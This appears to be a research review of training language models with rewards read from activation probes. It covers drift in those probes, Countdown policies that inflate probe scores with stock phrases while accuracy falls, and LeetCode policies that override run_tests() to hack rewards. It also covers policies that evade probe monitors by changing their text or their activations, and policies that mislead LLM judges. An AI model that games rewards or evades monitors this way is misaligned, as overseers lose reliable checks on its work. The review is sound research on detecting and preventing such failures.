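A common shift cancels only if the reward is the raw score, or logit. Many probes pass the logit through a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. Logits of 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, which are 0.46 apart. After a common shift of +4, the logits are 5 and 3, and the probabilities are only about 0.04 apart. If the trainer adds this probability to a verifier's score of 0 or 1, the probe then has almost no effect on differences in the total reward.

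Normalizing within the group enlarges the small gaps again, but it doesn't restore their proportions. With a sigmoid, the four answers in the table start with advantages of 1.32, 0.51, −0.51 and −1.32. After a shift of +4, they are 0.93, 0.68, 0.03 and −1.64. The third, the long bad answer, goes from clearly discouraged to very slightly encouraged, although the order of the scores hasn't changed.

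The simple fix is to use the probe's logit as the reward, rather than its probability. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* recommends this because the logit "keeps more dynamic range", although the paper's probe reads a frozen copy of the model, whose representations can't drift. The probability can still be used to set cutoffs.

### Splitting a rise in reward into behaviour and reading

A trainer who has kept the old weights can work out how much of a rise in reward comes from new behaviour and how much from drift, by scoring the new outputs with both copies. Write $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the old and new policies, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the rewards read from their activations. Then the rise in the mean reward is

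$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_0] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_1 - r_0]$$

The bracketed part is the behaviour part, which compares new and old outputs by scoring both with the old copy. The rest is the reading part, which is the change in score when the new copy scores the same new outputs. These are the selection and transmission parts of the Price equation, but computing them here requires only a sample of outputs and some extra passes through the old model.

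Suppose the share of good outputs rises from 50% to 60% during training. Good outputs always score 1, but the score of bad outputs drifts from 0 to 0.5 as the model's representations change. The mean reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A copy of the model from before training would give the new outputs an average of 0.6, so better outputs account for only 0.1 of the rise, and the changed representations account for the other 0.2.

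The split depends somewhat on which outputs are scored. If the trainer had scored the old outputs with both copies, reading would have been 0.25 and behaviour 0.05, because the old sample contains more bad outputs for the drift to affect. It makes sense to report both versions when they differ much.

The updates can still be sound when the reading part is large. In this example, any group with both good and bad outputs gets the same GRPO advantages as before, because there are only two possible scores and the good one is still higher. But the average reading part can also be zero while the margin collapses, if good outputs lose as much as bad ones gain. A trainer should therefore compute the reading part separately for good and bad outputs, which requires checking a sample independently. The behaviour part needs those checks too, because it includes any gains by the text route.

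### What the measures of drift miss

The most direct measure of drift is probe transfer, in which a probe is fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to a later one, using the same labelled texts. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which depends only on ranking and so doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the old probe could still rank problems well after scores had crossed its cutoff of zero. In ten collapsed runs from one starting model, mean scores were between +2 and +13 for underivable problems and between +22 and +27 for derivable ones. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so a new cutoff would have separated most underivable problems from derivable ones.

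AUROC can also change very little when the scores of a few texts shift a lot. If 2% of bad answers move from below every good answer to above every one, AUROC falls by only 0.02, but those answers would receive the highest rewards. A fixed test set may not contain any such answers if the policy only started writing them during training.

Another approach, which needs no labels, is to compare the activations directly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the relations among texts in one network match those in another, with 1 meaning identical geometry. *PRISM* (2026) reports a CKA of about 1.0 at every layer between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports 0.94 for reinforcement learning on a related measure based on each text's nearest neighbours, and finds that supervised fine-tuning with similar task performance changes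 the geometry much more.

These figures suggest that the overall geometry changes little, but they don't show that a fixed probe would keep working. CKA is designed to ignore shifts, uniform rescalings and rotations of the whole space, so a fixed probe could fail completely even when CKA is exactly 1. CKA also depends on the texts used to measure it. In *PRISM*, an intermediate training stage before reinforcement learning lowered the final layer's CKA to about 0.63 on mathematics prompts but only to 0.89 on Wikipedia. *RL's Razor* used Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training task, so its 0.94 may understate the change on the texts an internal reward would score.

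The angle between two directions can overstate how much separation a probe loses. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them to later versions trained from the same bases. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. For the versions trained on a stronger model's answers, the cosine formula predicts that a transferred probe keeps 82% to 86% of the available separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Only movement along $w$ changes a probe's score, so part of the rotation probably had no effect on it. Across entirely different models, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) likewise finds that better alignment of activations does not mean better probe transfer.

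Fitting a new probe after training tests whether a simple classifier can still find the property, but not whether the old probe still works. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a public version trained by GRPO. The direction separating reasoning prompts from factual questions had an average cosine of 0.453 between the two models, an angle of about 63°, yet a new probe on the trained version had an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.991, so the distinction was easy, and the representations could have lost some information without lowering the new probe's score.

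Fresh probes are most useful for distinguishing drift in a representation from loss of its content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small models with an objective that pulled activations toward their own reconstructions. Both old and new probes lost accuracy because the content was gone. Under ordinary continued training, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but the content remained. A map from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the old probes' performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of it, and the rest required stretching the space in some directions, which suggests that real drift is often a mixture of the textbook cases.

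### How well probes survive ordinary training

Researchers have known since at least 2022 that fine-tuning can distort features learned in pretraining. How much this harms a probe depends heavily on the kind of update and the property it detects. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on two open chat models, then applied twelve kinds of update and tested the unchanged probes 2,520 times. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, caused a loss that large in 43% of tests and left AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%.

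Privacy probes were the most fragile, with large losses in 57% of all tests, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe. In a smaller comparison, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, against 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. This larger loss is a concern for internal rewards because most of them read responses.

Most of this loss came from drift, since refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of it. Duan also fitted maps between old and new activations without using labels, and these repaired all 111 stale cases in a separate set of tests. A case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a modest threshold, but the fragile privacy probes recovered almost completely.

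Other studies find much better transfer. Tsatsos found that AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the collection used to fit the probes, even though some of the later models had trained on 800,000 examples. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompt collection as Duan's most stable probe, so the two studies may disagree less about fine-tuning than their headline numbers suggest. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes from the Mistral-7B base model worked on its chat version about as well as probes fitted to the chat version, with differences between −0.16 and +4.72 percentage points.

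Even there, cutoffs transferred less well than rankings. On a second set of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. On the models trained from a stronger model's answers, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, while AUROC changed by at most about 0.04. This shift could be harmless for a group-relative reward, but it would have changed a reward with a cutoff a lot.

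### Drift during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to shift representations less than supervised fine-tuning does, though the evidence is uneven. Tsatsos left reinforcement learning out of the main study because activations in the available checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, a change so small that it was unlikely to make a probe fail.

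Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from all the checkpoints together, so each feature kept the same direction. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, where only about ten features changed substantially. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a similar concentration of change in a few features after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

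In Du and colleagues' runs, the features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas and the breaks between steps, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem tended to weaken. The drift is small, but it may not affect all answers equally. If a probe puts weight on those formatting features, scores could rise more for answers with many short steps than for answers in continuous prose. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, so a trainer who waits until the end of a run to check for drift may have used a distorted reward for nearly all of it.

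Du and colleagues' results support reading from earlier layers. Nabi also found that representations shifted far more at the end of the network, with a cosine distance of 0.013 at the first layer and 0.511 at the last. The last-layer shift is much larger than in the checkpoints Tsatsos examined. But Nabi did not train the GRPO version, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from GRPO itself. Duan's LoRA updates damaged probes at most depths, so reading from an early layer is a sensible precaution but does not guarantee that a probe will keep working.

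*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) provides the clearest example of a probe losing accuracy during reinforcement learning. The probe identifies which item a prompt has paired with a given name. Over a run of GRPO training on code, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that this comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from rotation and how much from lost information. The coding reward didn't depend on the probe, so a probe can lose accuracy even when training isn't optimizing against it.

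*SAEPO* comes closest to a test of drift under an actual internal reward. The method feeds hidden states from the policy being trained into a pretrained, frozen sparse autoencoder. For each token, it measures how much the active features resemble those in correct answers to the same question, subtracts their resemblance to those in incorrect answers, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAEPO's mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 39.3% over three runs, compared with 36.0% for plain GRPO.

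On the same mathematics texts, the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them fell from 0.957 before training to between 0.932 and 0.940 after it. Of the 1,000 most frequently active features, 94% to 95% stayed in the top 1,000. The changes were smaller on code. The reward probably tolerates some drift because both sides of each comparison come from the same current weights, whereas a fixed probe compares new activations with a direction learned from old ones. But these averages are weak evidence about rare features, and *SAEPO* gives no such figures for plain GRPO, so it is unclear whether rewarding the features made them drift more.

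## How a policy can raise its score without doing better

Ordinary training raises or lowers an internal score more or less by accident. When the score is the reward, training favours any change that raises it. The policy can produce better outputs, outputs that the readout scores too highly (the text route), or the same outputs with different activations (the representation route).

Telling these causes apart takes a saved copy of the starting weights and an independent check of some outputs:

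| Cause of the higher score | Does the old copy score new outputs above old ones? | Does the current copy score the same outputs above the old copy's scores? | Does the check find the new outputs better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text route | Yes | No | No |
| Representation route | No | Yes | No |

Real runs usually mix these causes, so each may explain only part of the increase in score. Researchers who study these failures choose tasks that a program can check, such as puzzles and coding exercises, and record the program's more trustworthy results without using them to train the policy.

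### The Countdown experiment

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. The model gets three or four small integers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each integer exactly once to reach the target. Given 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, one answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A program gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else. In a course project at Stanford University, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the puzzle to test what happens when a very accurate probe replaces that program.

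The experiments used two checkpoints of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The imitation checkpoint had learned from worked examples and solved about 29% of puzzles. The verifier-trained checkpoint was the same model after 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the checking program as the reward, and solved about 55%.

The probe reads the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 held-out puzzles, its AUROC on the verifier-trained checkpoint was 0.982, compared with 0.562 for a probe on random tokens from the same reasoning. Picking the answer that the first probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Drift between the imitation and verifier-trained checkpoints did little harm, since a probe fitted to the imitation checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.953 on the verifier-trained one.

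Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained for 100 steps with the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the whole reward. The checking program went on scoring answers, but only for the record. They did this once from each checkpoint:

| Step | Probe, from verifier-trained start | Program, from verifier-trained start | Probe, from imitation start | Program, from imitation start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
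| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

When training started from the verifier-trained checkpoint, nothing looked wrong for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score climbed to 0.99 while the program's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. When training started from the imitation checkpoint, the two scores diverged immediately. The probe's average score for that checkpoint was already too high, at 0.47 against the program's 0.30, probably because the researchers had fitted the probe to the verifier-trained checkpoint's outputs.

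The program's scores may overstate how well both policies do, because it gives 0.1 to a wrong equation if the equation is readable. On held-out puzzles, the share of first answers that were correct fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in one run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the other.

A KL penalty applied throughout, but its coefficient was 0.001. In the run that started from the verifier-trained model, the final divergence was 0.37, so the penalty subtracted only about 0.0004 from the reward, while the probe's contribution rose by 0.54.

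### What the policy learned to write

The policies had learned to write like a model that solves puzzles. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock marker in the reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and verification words such as "this works" and "perfect". Solutions from the verifier-trained checkpoint contained 2.0 of the seven on average, and 15% contained at least three. Solutions from the policy that started from the imitation checkpoint and trained on the probe contained 4.3 on average, and all of them contained at least three.

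Those phrases were at first a fair sign of a good answer. In the verifier-trained checkpoint, how often they appeared had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, so a probe fitted to its outputs could easily learn the style along with the arithmetic. After the policy was trained with the probe as its reward, the correlation was 0.03. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

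Training did not have to invent any of this. In the verifier-trained checkpoint, one wrong solution in eight already had three or more markers.

Where the probe reads may have made the problem worse. It reads activations at a token before the final equation, and these depend only on the text up to that token, so the final equation can't affect the score. The probe worked well at first because the reasoning usually contained the equation, or most of it. Under the new reward, the policy could follow promising reasoning with a bad answer without lowering its score.

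The policy that started from the verifier-trained checkpoint ended up writing one answer after another, while the one that started from the imitation-trained checkpoint gave a single answer early. Both scored about 0.99. With one run per checkpoint, it's hard to know whether the difference came from the checkpoint or from chance.

### Which route did the Countdown policies take?

The stock phrases are good evidence that the policy raised its score through its text. It could also have done so through its representations, because Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the source copy from the latest checkpoint in every round. They call this copy a "frozen reference model", but it lagged behind the policy rather than staying fixed. They don't give the length of a round, so the lag may have been one update or many.

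Scoring the final outputs with the starting weights would show how much of the rise came from each route, but the paper reports no such comparison. The probe's good transfer between checkpoints doesn't answer the question, because the model drifted between them while training on the program's score, which put no optimization pressure on the probe.

The paper's term "gradient access" can also be misleading. The training software never differentiated through the probe, so the collapse happened without the reading term. The policy had "access" only in that its reward depended on the probe's score. Designs that gave the probe less influence, such as multiplying its score by the program's, did not collapse.

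It is uncertain how far the result generalizes, because Yeung and Ramaswamy used only one puzzle and one training algorithm. They also did not test whether the failure recurs at 1.5 billion parameters, where a similar probe had an AUROC of 0.974 and improved selection among 16 answers by 8.6 percentage points. The two failed runs and their evaluations cost about $185, so the missing tests would be cheap to run.

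### Did the probe's direction begin to control the answers?

A probe can predict correctness from a direction in the activations even if that direction plays no part in producing the answer. To test this with steering, Yeung and Ramaswamy took partly written solutions, added a vector along the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, and let the model write its answer. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length. A steering strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as the average activation.

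Before training on the probe, steering along the probe's direction at strength 1 gave an accuracy 0.02 higher than steering in a random direction. Across the three strengths tested, the difference ranged from −0.07 to +0.02. After the run from the verifier-trained start, the difference at strength 1 was +0.08. As a control, the researchers also steered along another direction that predicts correctness but was not part of the reward and is nearly at right angles to the probe's direction (a cosine of 0.038). Steering along this direction gave an accuracy about 0.02 lower than steering in a random one. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction some causal control over the answers.

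That would be an important finding, because it would mean that the reward had changed what a direction does inside the network as well as what the policy writes. But the samples are too small to establish it. Each test used about 100 partial solutions, and with that many independent attempts, the standard error of a difference like this is about 6 percentage points.

At strength 1, the trained policy got 25.3% right when steered along the probe's direction, 23.7% with no steering, and 17.0% when steered along a random direction. Most of the 8-point difference between the two directions comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. In the test of the control direction, which used the same checkpoint and strength, random steering gave 25.8%. Compared with that result, steering along the probe's direction would have had no positive effect. A fair test would use many random directions and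 several trained policies.

### Higher internal reward with fixed weights

The text route doesn't require training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows this with Octo, a model that controls a robot arm. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.) The experiment used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Octo's activations. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot, some were associated with success.

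The experiment then computed a reward from these features and used it to choose among candidate movement sequences in a simulator. The chosen sequences scored much higher on this reward than random ones. But the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices or a reward built from random features. Octo's usual method succeeded in all four.

Four episodes are far too few to show that the feature reward did harm, and much of the loss could come from the choosing procedure itself, given how badly random choices did. Random choices are therefore the better baseline, and compared with them, choosing by the feature reward greatly raised the internal reward with no visible gain in success. Octo's weights never changed, so drift can't explain this. A feature that correlates with success in a robot's ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to which movements cause success.

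### A probe penalty that prevented cheating

The most encouraging result comes from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, or earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The policy is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the tasks are programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the policy defines its own run_tests() in its answer, that function replaces the real tests.

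Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole 0.09% of the time. Without a countermeasure, it found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models exploited it on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

As a countermeasure, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations on hacked and honest answers to other LeetCode problems. During training, each answer the probe flagged lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn. The training did not backpropagate through the probe. In each of three 200-step runs, the model produced at most 3 hacked answers out of roughly 51,000 during training, and it never hacked afterward.

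The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random did worse. One of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. *Steering RL Training* suggests the probe may detect precursors of hacking, but three runs can easily differ by luck.

This experiment could be expected to go better than Countdown. The probe could only reduce the reward, and the policy still had to pass tests to earn any substantial reward. The probe was also fitted to the behaviour it was meant to prevent, which the policy almost never showed at the start. In Countdown, a high probe score alone was enough to earn substantial reward, and wrong answers with overly high probe scores were already common at the start.

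### Ten runs instead of three

The encouraging result did not hold for a simple penalty from a more general probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied the same loophole with ten runs per method and 400 steps per run. This follow-up states that its probes read the live copy. Its basic probe came from datasets unrelated to the coding task, which is closer to the position of a trainer who doesn't know what the policy will exploit. Most runs with a penalty from this probe still learned to hack, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the starting model.

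Some arithmetic shows how little the policy needed to do to get past this probe. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running, and a flag costs 3. If the probe catches a fraction $c$ of hacks, a hack that passes its own tests earns

$$3.5 - 3c$$

on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking took off. With 10% of them wrongly flagged, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$. Hacking is then the better bet unless the probe catches more than 75% of hacks. On a test set from before training, the general probe caught 51%, which puts the average hack at almost 2 points. Hacking could pay before the policy had learned anything about avoiding the probe.

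The policy did learn to avoid it, though. Wong and colleagues measured both routes by passing the policy's answers through the starting model as well as the current one. (The probe's score is a penalty here, so a policy gains when it goes down.)

In every run with the probe penalty, the text route appeared first, and the representation route appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. By then the same answers scored 0.24 lower on the current model, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37). A trainer who examined only the final model would see both effects and could easily attribute the failure to the wrong one.

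This is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary policy gradient can lead a policy to raise its score by changing its representations. The update contained no reading term, so the representations must have changed through shared weights.

The probe's readings fell by about 0.2 even in a run where the policy never learned to hack. That drift did not come from producing thousands of hacks, which could change how a policy represents hacking even with no probe in the reward. The run used a lower cutoff, and the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers. Every flag was a false alarm, so the policy escaped the penalty partly through changes in its activations. The probe also became worse at detecting real hacks, catching 48% of a stored set, down from 89%.

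The location of the drift also suggests that the penalty caused it. The drift was largest at layer 22, where the probe read, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9. The readings at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. However, the researchers chose layer 22 because the probe worked best there, so a general change in how the model represents hacking might also show up most strongly at that layer.

The follow-up also helps to explain the good result from 2025. Wong and colleagues fitted another probe to hacked coding answers from three earlier runs without a penalty, and this probe suppressed hacking. When they repeated those three runs with the same random seeds, the readings didn't drift. In runs with new seeds, the readings fell by 0.32, even though hacking stayed suppressed. A hacking rate near zero, like the one in *Steering RL Training*, therefore doesn't rule out the representation route.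 These runs used a somewhat easier set of problems, and easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor.

### The text route on other tasks

Wong and colleagues tried probe penalties on two more tasks. In one, the policy answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it writes short biographies and is rewarded so heavily for detail that it learns to make up facts. A simple probe penalty reduced neither problem. The biography probe detected 68% of the answers with invented facts in its own dataset, but only about 30% of those the policy produced as it learned to hack the reward.

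The difference between random and systematic mistakes probably explains much of this. A policy can't learn to exploit a simulated monitor whose errors are random, because no way of writing makes an error more likely. Over ten runs each, simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A real probe's mistakes follow patterns in the text or the activations, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them.

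A policy can also learn to mislead a separate language model that judges its text. The researchers examined three runs in which a large Qwen model was the judge, and its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other judges that weren't used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers, so much of what the policy learned worked on readers in general. This is a disadvantage of scoring the text, because a second monitor may share the first one's weakness. A shift in the policy's activations can affect an outside judge only through the text.

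In a few runs with heavy penalties, policies settled on trivial answers that made no attempt at the problem, because the probe flagged ordinary wrong answers but not these. The probe's readings of these answers had also drifted a long way, by 0.62 on average, so trivial answers and drift can work together to avoid the penalty.

Wong and colleagues cite research in which training with deception detectors as rewards led models to become honest in some cases and to evade the detectors in others.

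### Can a model shift its activations at will?

None of these results depends on a policy having information about its own activations. A model could also deliberately change its activations, with its weights fixed, because something in its context calls for it.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this to a limited degree. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They prompted a model with a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations along a chosen direction, and then asked it to produce activations that matched a particular label.

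In one version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence, so it could succeed by choosing suitable words. In another, the sentence was fixed, and only the activations could change. The models had some success at both. They did better with more examples, and with directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in the activations. They seemed unable to control most directions. This is only partly reassuring, because a useful probe is likely to read a direction with a clear meaning.

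In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The activations contained a stronger trace of the word when the models were told to think about it, although the written sentence was the same.

In both experiments, the request came from the prompt, and no one rewarded the models for success. The experiments show that the same sentence can produce different activations in different contexts. This matters for a reward because a policy writes part of its own context, so an opening remark could change a probe's scores for everything after it. Since the remark is part of the output, this would count as the text route, and it could also work on a frozen copy. The stock phrases in Countdown may have worked partly this way, but no one has tested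 that. Testing it would mean removing the phrases from the finished solutions and scoring what is left.

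## Computing the reward from a frozen copy of the model

A trainer can prevent the policy's representations from directly affecting the reward by saving a copy of the model before training and never updating it. The policy writes an answer, the training software feeds the finished text to the frozen copy, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. Because the probe never scores the policy's own activations, the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score throughout training. The transmission term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and any change in the average score comes from a change in what the policy writes.

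The guarantee holds because the score depends only on the text. This is also a weakness, because the score would not change if the policy came to encode that a claim was false but wrote it anyway. A frozen copy with a fixed probe is in effect an ordinary reward model with the policy's starting weights. Like any reward model, it overrates some texts, and a policy can learn to write them. This happened in Intuitor, a method that rewards confidence, when a frozen copy computed the scores.

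### How a frozen scorer goes stale

A fixed scorer also becomes less accurate as the policy's writing changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this for reward models that researchers fit to people's preferences between answers from the starting policy. The argument carries over to probes. Let $L_t(\phi)$ be the average error of a readout $\phi$ on the answers the policy writes at step $t$. Let $\phi_0$ be the readout with the lowest error on the starting policy's answers, and $\phi_t$ the one with the lowest error at step $t$. Then by definition

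$$L_t(\phi_0) \ge L_t(\phi_t)$$

and the two sides are usually equal only at the start. More labelled answers from the starting policy don't help, because they only bring the fitted readout closer to $\phi_0$.

Suppose a probe can detect whether an answer names a source but not whether the source exists. Before training, 70% of the answers that name a source are sound, so the most accurate score the probe can give them is 0.7. Training then rewards naming a source even on questions where the model knows of none, and invented sources become more common until only 30% of these answers are sound. The most accurate score is now 0.3, but the probe still gives 0.7, an error that arises without any drift in the activations.

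Ackermann and colleagues correct for this without collecting new labels. They weight each old labelled answer by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the starting policy was, then refit the scorer. In the example, each sound answer would count 3/7 as much as before and each unsound one 7/3 as much. A hundred old answers, 70 of them sound, would then count as 30 sound and 70 unsound ones, which gives the right score of 0.3. On summarization and chatbot tasks, policies trained this way did better than those trained with an uncorrected reward model. The method works poorly when a few old answers get enormous weights, and it can't help with a kind of answer that never appeared among the old ones. It shows that a trainer can refit the readout while the copy that supplies the activations stays frozen.

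How much this matters for probes is debatable. Prasad and colleagues argue that small probes leave less room for reward hacking than large reward models, because a small probe can express only simple functions of features the model already has. But a scorer goes stale in Ackermann and colleagues' sense only if it is too simple to match the true judgement on every text, which is more likely for a small probe than for a large model.

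### How RLFR teaches a model to correct itself

The best-known reward of this kind comes from Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), which Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published in February 2026. It trains Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google with 12 billion parameters, to deal with its own false claims. Checking such claims normally takes a person or a model with web search.

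Prasad and colleagues did that checking once, in advance, to get labels for four probes. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out nearly 5 million claims, searched the web for each, and found 23% unsupported. Gemma then tried to deal with each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of the attempts. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

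Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The frozen copy processes the answers. A localization probe, itself a small four-layer transformer, marks which tokens belong to the same factual claim.
3. A classification probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. The software keeps claims that score at least 0.7.
4. In a separate context, the policy learns that a grader has flagged the claim. It must choose to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a short continuation that does so. The software collects 32 of these interventions per claim.
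5. The frozen copy processes each intervention. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions.
6. The software compares the 32 rewards with one another and updates the policy.

The reward combines the probe score with the frozen copy's answers to prompted questions about each intervention. An intervention gets −0.2 if it is illegible or badly formatted, and 0 if it is too vague, talks about the grading set-up or doesn't carry out the chosen action. These checks serve as the legibility and relevance factors. Any other intervention gets the probe's estimated probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

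Retractions are easier than corrections, so the software multiplies their reward by 0.65. It also subtracts a handicap from each retraction's score and adjusts that handicap to keep retractions near 40% of the total. If they make up 60% at some step, the handicap rises by $0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.04$. The same retraction can therefore receive a lower reward at step 200 than at step 100, even though freezing the copy keeps the probe's score for it fixed.

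The handicap was useful because the policy at first learned to retract false claims rather than correct them. In the first 60 steps, the share of false claims caught by the probes that the policy successfully retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it successfully corrected fell from 4% to 3%. By step 96 it retracted 21% and corrected 10%, presumably because the handicap had reduced the reward for retracting. After all 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

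The reward also failed to correct Gemma's easy habit of retracting true claims that the classification probe had flagged by mistake. The reward rules give no positive reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of these wrongly flagged claims, depending on the run, and after training it maintained almost none. The reward probes couldn't discourage this because Prasad and colleagues had fitted them only to interventions on false claims, so retractions of true claims were outside the probes' training data even before the policy changed.

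### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions, with Gemini again deciding which claims are false. In this test the probes keep running after training. Whenever they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, and a vote among them settles whether to correct or retract. A reward probe then picks the best of the winning type, and the software inserts it into the answer before the policy continues. Averages over three training runs show what each part contributes:

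| Setting | False claims per answer |
|---|---:|
| Starting model | 17.5 |
| Trained policy, no interventions in the answer | 15.8 |
| Trained policy, interventions inserted | 9.6 |
| The same, counting what the interventions fix and damage | 7.4 |

The policy's own improvement accounts for 10 percentage points, a side effect of training that rewarded only the interventions. Placing interventions in the answer accounts for another 35. An early correction stops the policy from building on a mistake, and probably also makes the rest of the answer more careful.

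The interventions themselves account for the remaining 13 points. They resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer but also spoil about 0.9 true ones, so the net gain is 2.2.

Most of the reduction therefore requires the probes at run time. Someone who used the trained weights without them would get only the 10 points. The probes also help the untrained model, whose false claims fall by about 31% with one intervention per flagged claim, inserted into the answer. On the same terms, the reduction for the trained policy works out to about 57%, so training with the probe rewards added roughly 25 points.

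Two comparisons suggest that the policy would not have learned as much from simpler methods as it did from the probe rewards. In a single run, fine-tuning Gemma on the interventions used to fit the probes gave a reduction of 39% but did not improve the policy's unaided answers. Asking Gemma to grade its own interventions in words worked poorly. Selecting from 256 interventions by the untrained model resolved 34% of the caught false claims when the reward probes scored them and 22% when Gemma graded them in writing. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on those written grades hallucinated more than before.

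The policy didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 per answer, or about 59 with interventions inserted, compared with 63.6 for the starting model. Gemini preferred the policy's unaided answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics scores are less informative, because the starting model scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in this test set-up, compared with its published score of 83.8.

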